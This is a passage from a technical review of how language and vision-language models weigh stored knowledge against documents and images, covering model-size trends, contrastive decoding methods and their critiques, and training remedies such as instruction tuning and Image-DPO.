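The score of a single word is awkward to compare across models, because adding the same amount to every word's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two words' scores doesn't have this problem, and it equals the log-odds between them. The paper's figures for Cerebras-GPT therefore fit the odds description directly:

| | 111M | 1.3B | 13B |
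|---|---|---|---|
| **False statement** | | | |
| Lead of the correct answer without the text | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.10 |
| Change due to the text | −6.50 | −1.11 | −1.07 |
| Lead with the text | −5.53 | −0.27 | 1.03 |
| **Random word** | | | |
| Lead of the correct answer without the text | 6.27 | 9.41 | 10.42 |
| Change due to the text | −0.73 | −1.17 | −2.18 |
| Lead with the text | 5.54 | 8.24 | 8.24 |

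In the smallest model, a false statement counts as evidence of about 665 to 1 for the false answer, but in the largest only about 3 to 1. The prior odds for the correct answer also change, but by much less, rising from about 2.6 to 1 to about 8 to 1. The largest model therefore resists the false statement mainly because the statement shifts its odds less. Nearly all of the improvement occurs by 1.3 billion parameters, so extrapolating the power law to much larger models would be unwise.

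A random word in the prompt gets a larger boost in larger models, but the correct answer's lead over it grows even more. With the word in the prompt, the odds in favour of the correct answer are about 250 to 1 in the smallest model and about 3,800 to 1 in the largest. The largest model is therefore less likely than the smallest to answer "Telescope", even though its boost to that word is more than twice as large.

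The smallest models may also be weak partly because they had not learned the facts well. Prior odds of 2.6 to 1 suggest that the 111-million-parameter model had barely learned many of them, in which case following the false statement is not a failure to use memory. In Pythia, whose smallest model is nearly four times as large, the correct answer remained more likely on average at every size, even after a false statement.

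Kukreja and colleagues suggest that two processes grow with model size, one that copies words from the prompt and one that filters out claims that conflict with stored knowledge. This would be consistent with the separate attention heads for context and memory that other researchers found inside text models, but Kukreja and colleagues measured only outputs and didn't look for the components responsible.

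### Larger vision-language models that do worse

Saxena and colleagues looked for cases where a larger VLM does worse than a smaller one from the same family. They gave 19 models from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2) the same 29,386 questions from eight standard benchmarks. They compared every pair of sizes within a family on each benchmark category.

Saxena and colleagues counted a case of inverse scaling whenever the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than the larger one in a category with at least 20 questions. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-VL models had to choose the missing piece of a picture. The 4-billion-parameter model was right on 45 questions that the 30-billion-parameter model got wrong, and wrong on 9 that the larger model got right. This gave the smaller model a lead of 36 out of 150 questions, or 24 percentage points.

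Larger models usually did better, but the smaller model led by five or more questions in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. Many of these cases are probably noise, since a lead of five questions can easily arise by chance. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the smaller model was significantly better in 16 comparisons and the larger model in 2,478. When only the smallest and largest models of each family were compared, the smaller one led by five or more questions in just 9 of 666 comparisons.

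Whether these reversals tell us anything about language priors depends on the questions. Thirteen categories showed inverse scaling in at least three families. The table groups them by how likely it is that a learned expectation would contradict the picture, and adds two other categories whose names suggest a closer connection:

| Category | Typical task | Would a learned expectation contradict the picture? |
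|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, multi-view reasoning, object localisation, relative reflectance | find the missing piece, or say which way the camera moved | no |
| Forensic detection | pick the real photograph | no, though it depends on what photographs usually look like |
| Organic chemistry, investment, thermodynamics | answer a university-level question | no, since learned knowledge should help |
| Driving, scenes, emotion, relations, coarse perception | describe an ordinary picture | rarely |
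| Visual illusion | judge a misleading picture | possibly |
| Hallucination | reject something the picture doesn't show | possibly |

This classification rests mostly on the names of the categories and a few published examples. But it is fairly clear that the strongest cases don't involve prior knowledge. No one has learned which piece completes an unfamiliar photograph, so a model that picks the wrong piece isn't answering from memory.

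Visual illusions are an exception, with the smaller model scoring higher in 11 of 47 comparisons (23%), far above the overall rate. In one, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 15 points higher than the 235-billion-parameter version. Larger models may recognise a well-known illusion and repeat the textbook answer, as the models in Vo and colleagues' tests seemed to do with altered illusions, but this should help on unaltered illusions, where the textbook answer is correct. The 11 cases also share models, so one weak model can produce several of them, and none remains significant after the full correction. The hallucination category had only one such case.

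*On the Limits of Scale* is good evidence that larger VLMs can be worse than smaller ones at particular visual skills, but it doesn't show whether they rely more on language priors.

### Reversed arrows

Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026) tested learned expectations in models of different sizes in *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*. A UML class diagram describes the parts of a program as labelled boxes joined by arrows. An arrow from "Dog" to "Animal" can mean that a dog is a kind of animal. The researchers reversed the arrow, so that the diagram showed an animal as a kind of dog, and asked the model whether the relation held in a given direction. The prompt explained the notation and told the model to ignore what it knew about the names.

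They tested Qwen3 and InternVL3.5 at four sizes each. Accuracy on the reversed diagrams was:

| Family | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B or 38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 21.7% | 32.2% | 76.1% | 80.3% |
| InternVL3.5 | 39.1% | 1.7% | 15.0% | 18.8% |

Larger Qwen3 models seem to do better, while larger InternVL3.5 models seem to do worse. But a model can also fail because it can't read arrows at all. To check for this, Cheng and colleagues replaced the names with initials, such as "D" and "A", which carry no expectation. On these diagrams, InternVL3.5-4B was right only 12.4% of the time and InternVL3.5-8B 49.2%, although always answering "true" would score about 50%. InternVL3.5-2B failed both this test and a test of reading the names. Cheng and colleagues conclude that InternVL3.5's apparent decline is largely an artefact, because if a model can't read arrows even without misleading names, its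 results are little evidence of how much it relies on those names.

Four models passed both tests: the three larger Qwen3 models and InternVL3.5-38B. Reversing the arrow lowered their accuracy by an average of 32.9 points, close to the 33.5-point average for all eight models, so poor reading alone doesn't explain the effect of expectation. The two largest models both passed, but their accuracy on reversed diagrams was 80.3% and 18.8%. A model's family evidently matters at least as much as its size.

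Larger Qwen3 models also did not always do better. When the diagram had three classes and both arrows were reversed, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 32.2%, below the 8-billion-parameter model (44.0%) and even the smallest (35.1%). The third class makes the diagram harder to read and also adds a second conflict, and the result doesn't separate these two effects.

The prompt told the models to go by the diagram, so this study measures one half of pair accuracy. It doesn't show whether larger models would follow the arrow without that instruction, or whether they could ignore the arrow if asked to.

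### What else changes with size

Two sizes of a VLM rarely differ only in the size of the backbone. Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Perceptual Observatory* that most model families enlarge the language model and reuse nearly the same vision encoder. A larger model may then have more knowledge to set against the same visual evidence. Under the odds description, this would produce more answers from memory.

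Other families change the encoder partway through. Saxena and colleagues list the encoder of every model they tested:

| Family | Encoder in the smaller models | Encoder in the larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.3B parameters (2B and 4B) | 0.4B (8B and above) |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.3B (up to 14B, and the 30B model) | 5.5B (38B and 241B) |
| Gemma 3 | 0.4B | the same, with identical weights |
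| Molmo 2 | 0.4B | the same design |

In the UML results, Qwen3's accuracy on reversed diagrams rose from 32.2% to 76.1% between 4 and 8 billion parameters, which is also where the encoder changes. The only InternVL3.5 model that passed both reading tests is also the only one of the four with the much larger encoder. In both families, better vision could explain part of what looks like an effect of language-model size.

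A different encoder doesn't explain most of the reversals on standard benchmarks, because 271 of the 375 involve two models with the same type of encoder. Anvekar and colleagues also found uneven trends within a single model family. They showed Qwen2.5-VL a celebrity's face and asked it to find the same person among four pictures. When the pictures were heavily restyled, accuracy was 22.6% at 3 billion parameters, 10.0% at 7 billion and 31.6% at 72 billion. Accuracy can evidently fall and then rise as models get larger, even when a task requires only matching faces.

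Image size is easier to isolate because an experimenter can change it while keeping the model fixed. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, did this with 26 models and four benchmarks of high-resolution pictures. They fitted the formula

$$L=e_\infty+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{R^{\beta}}$$

where $L$ is the share of wrong answers, $N$ is the size of the backbone and $R$ is the number of tokens that the image takes up. The first term is the error that would remain however large both became, and the other constants determine how quickly error falls as each one grows. The benchmarks don't set images against prior knowledge, so the remaining error isn't a measure of language priors. Zhao and colleagues also note that larger models in a series often have a different encoder or projector, so even the term for $N$ may include better vision.

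The same approach would be useful with counterfactual images. If a model stopped giving the expected answer when the image took up more tokens, weak visual evidence would be a likely cause. Cheng and colleagues tried something similar, enlarging their diagrams to as much as four times the original area. The effect of reversing the arrow stayed at 33 to 34 points in the open models, which suggests that the small size of the images didn't cause the effect.

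Comparisons among the text models also have confounds. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on questions with passages, Kortukov and colleagues used models that had learned to follow instructions, and the Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models had no instruction tuning. The amount of training text also increased with model size in Cerebras-GPT, but was the same for every size of Pythia. Since both families showed the same signs, the amount of training text probably doesn't fully explain those results.

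### Do the trends match?

The trends for documents and pictures can't yet be compared because the studies measure different quantities. The best evidence for text is that false statements shift larger models' log-odds less when the prompt gives no instruction. No study described here measures this shift across model sizes for pictures. The UML study measures how well models follow an instruction, and *On the Limits of Scale* mostly measures visual skills.

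Picture studies that don't tell the model which source to use have also produced conflicting results. On Vo and colleagues' altered pictures, the larger Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected answer more often than the smaller one. But Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that, on recoloured objects, larger models in two families favoured the visible colour more often than smaller ones. Both results could be true if larger models have stronger expectations and also read colours better.

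WhatIfVis comes closest to a matched test. Its gap between sentences and pictures widened with model size in all three families, but it measures pair accuracy and has only two sizes per family. Other studies within VLMs don't add a clear trend. Lietzow and colleagues found that larger models were better at ignoring a picture, while the gap between named and pictured subjects in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* changed unevenly with size.

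Gemma 3 would suit a better test because its three sizes share one frozen encoder. An experimenter could give each size the same contradicting fact as a sentence and as a picture, and measure how far the sentence and the picture each shift the log-odds without an instruction. Repeating the test with instructions to use or ignore the evidence would give pair accuracy on the same items. If larger models shifted less in response to both sentences and pictures, the matching trends would still be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Many unrelated abilities improve with size, so two separate mechanisms could easily change in the same direction.

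## Remedies applied when the answer is chosen

If models rely on memory over documents and over pictures for the same reason, a remedy for one problem should also help with the other. The easiest remedies to compare change only how the model picks the next word, not its weights. The best known of these is contrastive decoding, which has almost the same formula in both fields.

### One formula for documents and pictures

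Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, call their version for documents context-aware decoding. It runs the model twice for every word of the answer, once with the document and once without. If $z_d(y)$ and $z_0(y)$ are the scores of a word $y$ in the two runs, its new score is

$$(1+a)\,z_d(y)-a\,z_0(y)$$

The constant $a$ sets the strength of the correction, and $a=0$ gives ordinary decoding. The formula favours words whose scores rise when the document is present.

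For pictures, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, replace the run without a document by a run on a noisy copy of the image:

$$(1+a)\,z_v(y)-a\,z_{v'}(y)$$

Here $v$ is the original image and $v'$ is the noisy copy. The noise is meant to make the model rely more on its expectations. As Leng and colleagues added noise to a picture of a black banana among other fruit, "black" became less probable than "yellow" and "green".

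Visual contrastive decoding also has a plausibility cut-off. It keeps a word only if its probability given the original image is at least a fraction $\beta$ of the top word's. Without the cut-off, the subtraction could promote an absurd word just because the noise had made it even less likely.

The odds description shows what the contrast does to two competing answers. If the run without the document gives log-odds $\pi_0$ and the document adds evidence $e$, the contrast gives

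$$(1+a)(\pi_0+e)-a\,\pi_0=\pi_0+(1+a)\,e$$

Strictly, Shi and colleagues' method keeps the prior at full weight and counts the evidence $1+a$ times, although they describe it as downweighting prior knowledge. With $a=1$, this squares the evidence ratio. If the prior odds are 99 to 1 for "four" and a picture gives evidence of 20 to 1 for a fifth leg, the evidence becomes 400 to 1 and "five" is favored by about 4 to 1. If a blurred picture gives only 2 to 1, the evidence becomes 4 to 1 and "four" is still favored by about 25 to 1.

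A larger $a$ would eventually overturn that lead too, but the cut-off prevents it. In the ordinary run on the blurred picture, "four" leads by about 50 to 1. Leng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, which means the method cannot overturn a lead of more than 10 to 1, so the cut-off removes "five" before the contrast can raise its score.

### A worked example

Suppose that a VLM sees the five-legged horse and $a=1$. (The scores are invented.)

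| | "four" | "five" | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 2.0 | 1.5 | about 1.6 to 1 for "four" |
| Degraded image | 3.0 | 0.5 | about 12 to 1 for "four" |
| Twice the first row minus the second | 1.0 | 2.5 | about 4.5 to 1 for "five" |

The clear image cut the odds of "four" over "five" from 12:1 to 1.6:1, so it supplied evidence of about 7.4:1 for "five". "Four" was still ahead when this evidence was counted once, but the contrast counts it twice, which puts "five" ahead.

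If the model never read the image, both runs give 3.0 and 0.5. Twice the first run minus the second is again 3.0 and 0.5, and no value of $a$ changes this. Shi and colleagues note the same for a document that has no influence on the answer. Contrastive decoding only amplifies evidence that the model has registered, so it might correct a utilization failure but not a perception failure.

Another kind of failure is possible mainly with pictures. Removing a document leaves the question intact, so "Who heads the ministry?" still leads the model to the minister it remembers. But adding noise to a picture of a five-legged horse can hide the horse as well as its extra leg. If the question mentions only "this animal", the model then has much less reason to expect four legs.

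Suppose that the model scores "four" at 3.0 and "five" at 1.0 with the clear image, and at 1.5 and 1.0 with the degraded one. The contrast produces 4.5 and 1.0, so the wrong answer's lead grows from 2.0 to 3.5. Recognising a horse counts as evidence for "four", and the formula amplifies it like any other evidence. The two methods use the same formula, but the run they subtract doesn't always measure the same thing.

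### The first results

Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on Longpre and colleagues' swapped passages, the original passages, and the memo trap's unusual endings to famous phrases. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers without context-aware decoding and with it at $a=1$.

| Model | Swapped passages | Original passages | Memo trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 14.7 → 29.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 | 28.4 → 41.0 |
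| GPT-Neo 20B | 16.1 → 36.8 | 22.8 → 32.1 | 37.1 → 57.3 |
| LLaMA 30B | 9.6 → 37.7 | 23.8 → 34.0 | 25.8 → 50.6 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0 → 77.1 | 85.5 → 82.5 | 82.0 → 88.7 |

LLaMA gave the swapped answer almost four times as often, although it still missed most of them. Its score also rose by 10 points on the original passages, which had no planted contradictions, so overriding memory can't be the only benefit. FLAN-T5, the only instruction-tuned model tested, followed the passages far better from the start. It gained little on the swapped passages and lost three points on the original ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to its earlier training on those questions.

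They also tried seven sizes of OPT and report that the gain on both conflict tests grew with size, which they take as a sign that larger models rely more on memory. On swapped passages, though, the gain fell from 18.1 points at 13 billion parameters to 14.3 at 30 billion.

Leng and colleagues studied object hallucination, in which a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, often because they usually appear in such scenes. Their main benchmark, POPE, consists of questions about whether a given object is in an ordinary photograph, and the right answer is "yes" half the time. On one set of photographs, the method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3% to 87.7%. On counting questions from another benchmark, MME, the model's score rose from 124.7 to 138.3, but this gain is smaller than the standard deviation over five runs. Neither result shows whether the method helps when a picture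 contradicts common knowledge.

### Documents that add nothing or mislead

Context-aware decoding can make answers worse when the passage doesn't contradict the model's memory. *AdaCAD* (2024) tested it on such passages and found that it did about 24% worse than greedy decoding, which picks the highest-scoring word.

The formula can cause this when the model doesn't need the passage to find the right answer. Suppose the right answer is "Paris" and the model gives it a score of 5 with or without the passage. The passage also mentions the Seine, which raises the score of "Seine" from 1 to 4. The contrast leaves "Paris" at 5 but raises "Seine" to 7, so the model chooses "Seine".

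*AdaCAD* therefore adjusts $a$ for each word according to how much the document changes the model's probabilities. The highest value of $a$ within an answer averaged 0.45 on swapped passages and 0.28 on passages without a conflict. *AdaCAD* roughly matched greedy decoding when there was no conflict and beat it by 11.2% when there was. A rival method, COIECD, switches between two modes, one for strong conflict and one for weak. It scored 2.8% lower than *AdaCAD* without a conflict and 12% lower with one.

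*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) shows that adaptive methods still overwrite some correct answers. In one example, the question was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model answered "Michael Gambon" without the passage, and the passage confirmed it. Context-aware decoding and two adaptive variants all changed the answer to "Richard Harris".

Tao and Agrawal replace the constant adjustment with a choice at each word:

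1. If the passage hardly changes the probabilities and the model is confident without it, use the scores from the run without the passage.
2. Otherwise, if the model is confident with the passage, use the scores from that run.
3. If neither condition holds, use a contrastive method.

They chose the thresholds on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same question sets as in their first reported results. On that model and those questions, adding the choice to context-aware decoding raised average accuracy by 27.6 points. The contrastive step handled only about 1 to 2% of the words.

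They then removed the contrastive step altogether and tested the model on 100 questions of each kind:

| Decoding | Passage restates the answer | Passage misleads | Passage corrects the model | Swapped passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 48% | 50% | – | – |
| With passage | 83% | 29% | 64% | 52% |
| Choice without contrast | 85% | 31% | 62% | 52% |
| Full method | 85% | 31% | 62% | 51% |

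The contrast did not improve Llama-3.1-8B's score on swapped passages, although it had nearly quadrupled LLaMA's score on the same kind of test. The newer model is instruction-tuned and was prompted to use only the references, so it may have needed less correction.

The choice between runs also gave little protection against misleading passages. Accuracy fell from 50% without them to 29% with them, and the full method raised it only to 31%. A decoding rule can measure how much a passage changes the model's answer, but it can't check whether the passage is true, so it can't distinguish a false claim from a correction.

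### Other explanations for the gains on images

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that the gains on POPE have nothing to do with better use of the image. They offer two other causes, the first of which is a shift towards "yes". With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5-7B produced these results on two parts of the benchmark:

| | Accuracy, COCO random | "Yes" answers | Accuracy, GQA adversarial | "Yes" answers |
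|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 87.1% | 39.2% | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Noisy image alone | 76.7% | 28.2% | 71.5% | 41.3% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6% | 46.4% | 78.0% | 63.3% |

Noise in the image makes the model answer "no" more often, so visual contrastive decoding, which subtracts the noisy run, pushes it towards "yes". This raised accuracy where the model had answered "yes" too rarely and lowered it where "yes" was already too frequent. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt raised a larger LLaVA's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.2%, while visual contrastive decoding raised it to 89.2%.

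The results by question type also count against the intended explanation. POPE's adversarial questions ask about absent objects that often appear with the ones in the picture, so a method that weakens expectations should help most there. But on the COCO photographs, all three of Yin and colleagues' models improved least on these questions, and two became less accurate.

The second cause is the cut-off. Leng and colleagues compared their method with sampling, in which the model draws each word at random according to its probability. If the correct answer, "no", has a probability of 91.2% and "yes" has 8.8%, sampling gives the wrong answer about one time in eleven. The cut-off removes "yes", so the model always answers "no", as it would with greedy decoding. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) finds that sampling with only the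 cut-off becomes more like greedy decoding as $\beta$ rises.

In Yin and colleagues' nine comparisons on GQA photographs, the cut-off produced between 52% and 93% of the gain from visual contrastive decoding, so their claim that it accounts for nearly all the gains is too strong for some of the comparisons. Their results with greedy decoding, where the cut-off can't help, are stronger evidence against the method, because the share of captions that mentioned an absent object rose from 21.6% to 25.4%.

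Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reply in *CONCOR*. They agree that POPE can reward a shift towards "yes", and measure the contrast itself instead. Each question shows a photograph and lists five objects, only one of which is present in the main test. Before applying any cut-off, they calculate how much the contrast changes the true object's average lead over the others. In the horse example, the contrast changes the lead of "five" over "four" by 2.0.

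They compared four methods that differ in how they produce the run to subtract. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy without any of them was 71.1%.

| Method | Change in the second run | Contrast favours the true object | Accuracy, $a=1$ | Accuracy, $a=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding | noise on the image | 41.6% of questions | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | a disruptive instruction | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
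| SID | only image tokens that receive little attention | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | image representations altered according to attention | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

Visual contrastive decoding corrected 62 answers but made 100 correct ones wrong. The criticism therefore holds for the original method here, but not for contrastive decoding in general. A second run that works well for one model can work badly for another. In InstructBLIP with 13 billion parameters, ICD favoured the true object on only 5.6% of questions.

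### Changing attention, neurons and scores together

An, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Vision Language Models via Knowledge Conflict Mitigation*, work with VLMs that look up a document about a picture. The picture might show a tower, and the document might give its date of construction. Their method makes four changes without further training:

- **Attention.** They divide each head's average attention to the image by its average attention to the document. If the ratio is 2, they halve the head's attention to the image. If it is 0.5, they double its attention to the document.
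- **Neurons.** They set a random 30% of the activations in the last MLP layer to zero, to weaken stored knowledge.
- **Document scores.** They add word scores computed at the document's own tokens, with weights that shrink exponentially with distance from the end of the prompt.
- **Mixing.** They add the scores of the unmodified model without the document, giving each set of scores more weight when the other is uncertain.

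The last step is the reverse of context-aware decoding, which subtracts the scores from the run without the document.

An and colleagues added the changes to LLaVA-1.5 one at a time, and accuracy rose with each on both sets of questions. Because the changes accumulated, this doesn't show what each would do alone. Varying the share of deactivated neurons made little difference, which they take as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that those neurons had little effect on the answers. The exponential weights fall so quickly that the last three tokens of a document receive about 95% of the total weight, however long the document is.

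They also ran both contrastive methods on the same VLMs with the same retrieved documents. The table shows accuracy on InfoSeek, a set of multiple-choice questions that require specialised knowledge, and on OK-VQA, which tests common knowledge.

| | LLaVA-1.5, InfoSeek | InstructBLIP, InfoSeek | LLaVA-1.5, OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 39.2% | 8.7% | 45.1% |
| Document, ordinary decoding | 52.0% | 23.4% | 46.2% |
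| Context-aware decoding | 52.1% | 26.6% | 56.4% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 53.9% | 23.3% | 57.8% |
| An and colleagues' method | 58.7% | 31.9% | 60.9% |

Neither contrastive method is consistently better than the other. On OK-VQA, the documents alone added only about one point, but each method added at least ten. Part of this gain may come from making sampling less random, as Yin and colleagues would predict. That can't fully explain the gains from An and colleagues' own method, which also improved results on InfoSeek with greedy decoding, where there is no random sampling.

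Their gains may not come mainly from better use of documents either. LLaVA's accuracy on InfoSeek rose by 5.7 points with perfect documents (retrieval score 100%), 6.7 with the top search result (58.4%) and 6.1 with the second result (10.6%). If the method mainly helped the model use documents, the gain should have shrunk as the documents got worse.

The attention step would probably make questions about the five-legged horse harder to answer correctly. An and colleagues assume that heads attending mostly to the image bring in parametric knowledge, which is plausible when the picture only identifies a tower. When the picture contradicts memory, those heads may carry the visual evidence. Ortu and colleagues found that weakening image-favouring heads while strengthening memory-favouring ones made answers from memory more common. A remedy for document conflicts in a VLM can therefore make the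 model less likely to follow the image.

### Prompts that stress the document or the image

Prompting is the simplest remedy because it needs no access to the model's scores. For documents, Shi and colleagues say that a prompting method by Zhou and colleagues (2023) works only with large models that have learned to follow instructions. Tao and Agrawal's prompt tells the model to use "only the references above", so a model that adopts a false date from a passage may simply be following the instruction, which complicates their criticism.

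WhatIfVis, by Li and colleagues, offers the closest comparison between documents and images. Instructions to use or ignore the evidence changed the answers as intended on 43% of items when the evidence was given as sentences and 15% when it was given as images. Vo and colleagues gained only 1.9 points by telling models to answer from the image alone. Prompts that stress the source therefore seem to work better for text, although the sentences in WhatIfVis also state the answer outright.

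Other prompts change the task instead of stressing the source. Ling and colleagues asked for a description, which turns part of the picture into text. Vo and colleagues hinted at an unusual number of legs, which acts on the prior. Paraselli and colleagues asked for reasoning first, but this mostly failed to narrow the gap between named and pictured subjects.

Prompts need the same controls as contrastive decoding. The prompt "Answer Yes if possible" improved accuracy on POPE without giving the model any reason to look more carefully at the picture. An experimenter testing a prompt on counterfactual images could add ordinary pictures and check that the model answers "five" only when the picture shows a fifth leg.

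## Remedies by training and steering, and whether they carry from text to images

Unlike decoding rules and prompts, training changes a model's weights, so it can change how much the model relies on memory. There is good evidence that ordinary training already does this.

### Reliance on context during instruction tuning

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses, a stage called instruction tuning. Many of these examples include a document, so one would expect instruction tuning to make models better at using documents. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Context-Parametric Inversion* by testing models repeatedly during the tuning, not just before and after.

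They tuned Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three common instruction datasets and recorded how often each model gave the answer found in the context in three tests. The first test used biographies of 500 real people in which a program had swapped details such as names and achievements. The second had 400 questions about invented passages on false world events, with the answer at varying places in the passage. The third was the memo trap, which uses unusual endings to famous phrases.

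The share of Llama2-7B's answers that followed the context rose from 30% to 60% early in tuning, then fell to about 35%. On the false world events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Meanwhile, the model's average score on standard benchmarks, one of which tests reading comprehension, kept rising. The peak often came well before the model had seen the whole dataset once, so the decline doesn't look like ordinary overfitting. It persisted even with a prompt to prioritize the context.

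Goyal and colleagues blame examples that the model can answer from memory. A model asked which instrument Emmy played needs the passage that mentions she loved playing the violin. If the question and passage are about Einstein instead, the model can use either the passage or its memory.

Training changes the weights most in response to examples on which the model does badly. Suppose the model starts by giving "violin" a probability of 0.05 for Emmy and 0.6 for Einstein. Its loss (the negative logarithm of the probability) is then about 3.0 for Emmy and 0.5 for Einstein. Examples like Emmy's therefore have the most influence at first, and the model learns from them to read the passage. Once it does so reliably, its loss on them is small, so examples like Einstein's have more influence. The model can lower its loss on those further by drawing on memory.

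Goyal and colleagues derived this sequence mathematically for a one-layer transformer. In Llama2-7B, attention to the context also rose and then fell, but they don't claim that this caused the change in answers.

Other explanations fit less well. Goyal and colleagues still saw the decline after removing any overlap between the training and test facts. They also saw it when they trained on only the examples in one dataset that came with a context, roughly 30% of the total.

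Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*. They link the loss to the chat template, the fixed format that marks which text comes from the user. They found that few examples in instruction datasets depend on the user's text, so a model may learn to give that text less weight. Marking the examples that do depend on it during training improved performance on tasks that require the context. But a shortage of such examples can't fully explain the decline, which also occurs in context-only training, where every example has a context.

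Instruction tuning appears to have a milder effect in comparisons of finished models. In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), instruction-tuned models from three families accepted a bare false statement less often than their base versions. When a coherent passage supported the false fact, both versions followed it 88 to 100% of the time. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) also found that base models mostly follow contradicting context at least as much as tuned ones, though Qwen3-8B was an exception.

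These comparisons would not show a rise and fall in between. Llama2-7B went from 30% to 35% overall, which looks like almost no change. Rejecting an unsupported false statement is also often sensible. The decline on the memo trap is harder to justify, because the user has asked for the unusual ending.

### The same explanation for images

VLMs go through a similar stage, visual instruction tuning, in which they learn from questions about mostly ordinary pictures. "What colour is the banana?", asked about a photograph of a yellow banana, is like the question about Einstein, because the model can answer it without looking. "Which of the two people is holding the umbrella?" is like the question about Emmy, because the model needs the picture to answer it. If the explanation carries over to VLMs, their use of counterfactual images should also rise and then fall during this stage.

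None of the VLM studies described here tracks this during tuning. An experimenter could do so by saving a VLM at regular intervals and testing each version on recoloured objects. An early rise in accuracy would mean little, since a model with an untrained projector can't read pictures at all and can only improve. A later fall would be informative if the model could still name the colours of unfamiliar shapes.

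### Training on documents that contradict memory

Training on examples that contradict memory should strengthen a model's reliance on documents, if examples that agree with memory weaken it. Longpre and colleagues had already shown this with swapped passages, but a model trained that way may learn to follow any passage, including one that doesn't answer the question.

Li, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, tried to prevent this. They fine-tuned T5 and PaLM models of 3 to 540 billion parameters on four kinds of example:

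| Passage in the example | Answer the model learns to give |
|---|---|
| Supports the true answer | the true answer |
| Altered to support a false answer | the false answer |
| Irrelevant to the question | the answer it gave before fine-tuning, without a passage |
| None | the answer it gave before fine-tuning, without a passage |

The model also had to state whether its answer came from the context. In one test, an altered passage put Roger Waters and David Gilmour in The Rolling Stones. The fine-tuned T5 answered The Rolling Stones, while the original T5 and two other fine-tuned versions answered "Pink Floyd".

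When a passage is irrelevant, the training target is the model's own earlier answer, even if that answer was wrong. If the target were the true answer, the model would sometimes have to produce a fact that is neither in the passage nor in its memory. It could do so only by memorising the answer during fine-tuning, which is how T5 had learned to neglect passages in the tests by Longpre and colleagues. Li, Rawat and colleagues report that their method made models more responsive to relevant passages and harder to distract with irrelevant ones.

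Later work has used contradicting examples in the same way. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), for example, adds them to the training data of a system that answers from retrieved documents. The benefit seems narrow, though. Goyal and colleagues found that training on questions with swapped names improved performance on similar questions but not on other kinds of conflict. If such training doesn't carry over from questions about passages to the memo trap, it is hard to be confident that it would carry over to pictures.

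Fine-tuning can also damage a model. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a context made its answers more faithful but cut its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. Shorter answers explained only part of the drop. *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* reports that simple fine-tuning for reasoning from unfamiliar premises often degraded the model's stored knowledge.

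Where the false fact appears in the training example seems to matter. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained models on false answers with or without a supporting document. The models that saw the documents kept more of their original knowledge. If the evidence for an answer is in the prompt, the model can learn to use it and has less need to store the answer in its weights.

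### Preference training and ViLP

Preference training gives a model an answer to avoid as well as the answer to give, which is all that fine-tuning provides. In the most common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example pairs a prompt with a better and a worse response, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. For documents, the obvious choice is to use the context answer as the better response and the prior answer as the worse. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) credits Bi and colleagues with using alignment training to teach models when to trust a context.

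When this kind of training is applied to images, the model can learn to prefer one response because it sounds more plausible, without using the image. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces Image-DPO, which keeps the question and answer fixed and changes the image.

They developed it alongside a test called ViLP, which has 300 questions with three pictures each. One picture fits the expected answer and the other two call for unusual ones. A question about the shape of a soccer ball, for instance, comes with a picture of a ring-shaped ball. In the main version, a sentence before the question hints at the expected answer. Without a picture, GPT-4o gave the expected answer 92% of the time and never an unusual one. With the pictures, it got 66.2% of the unusual answers right, compared with 98.3% for people.

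Removing the hint raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's score from 35.3% to 41.5% but lowered GPT-4o's to 56.0%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the hint helps stronger models work out what the question is about. If so, the main version of the test, which includes the hint, measures more than the strength of the language prior.

#### What Image-DPO rewards

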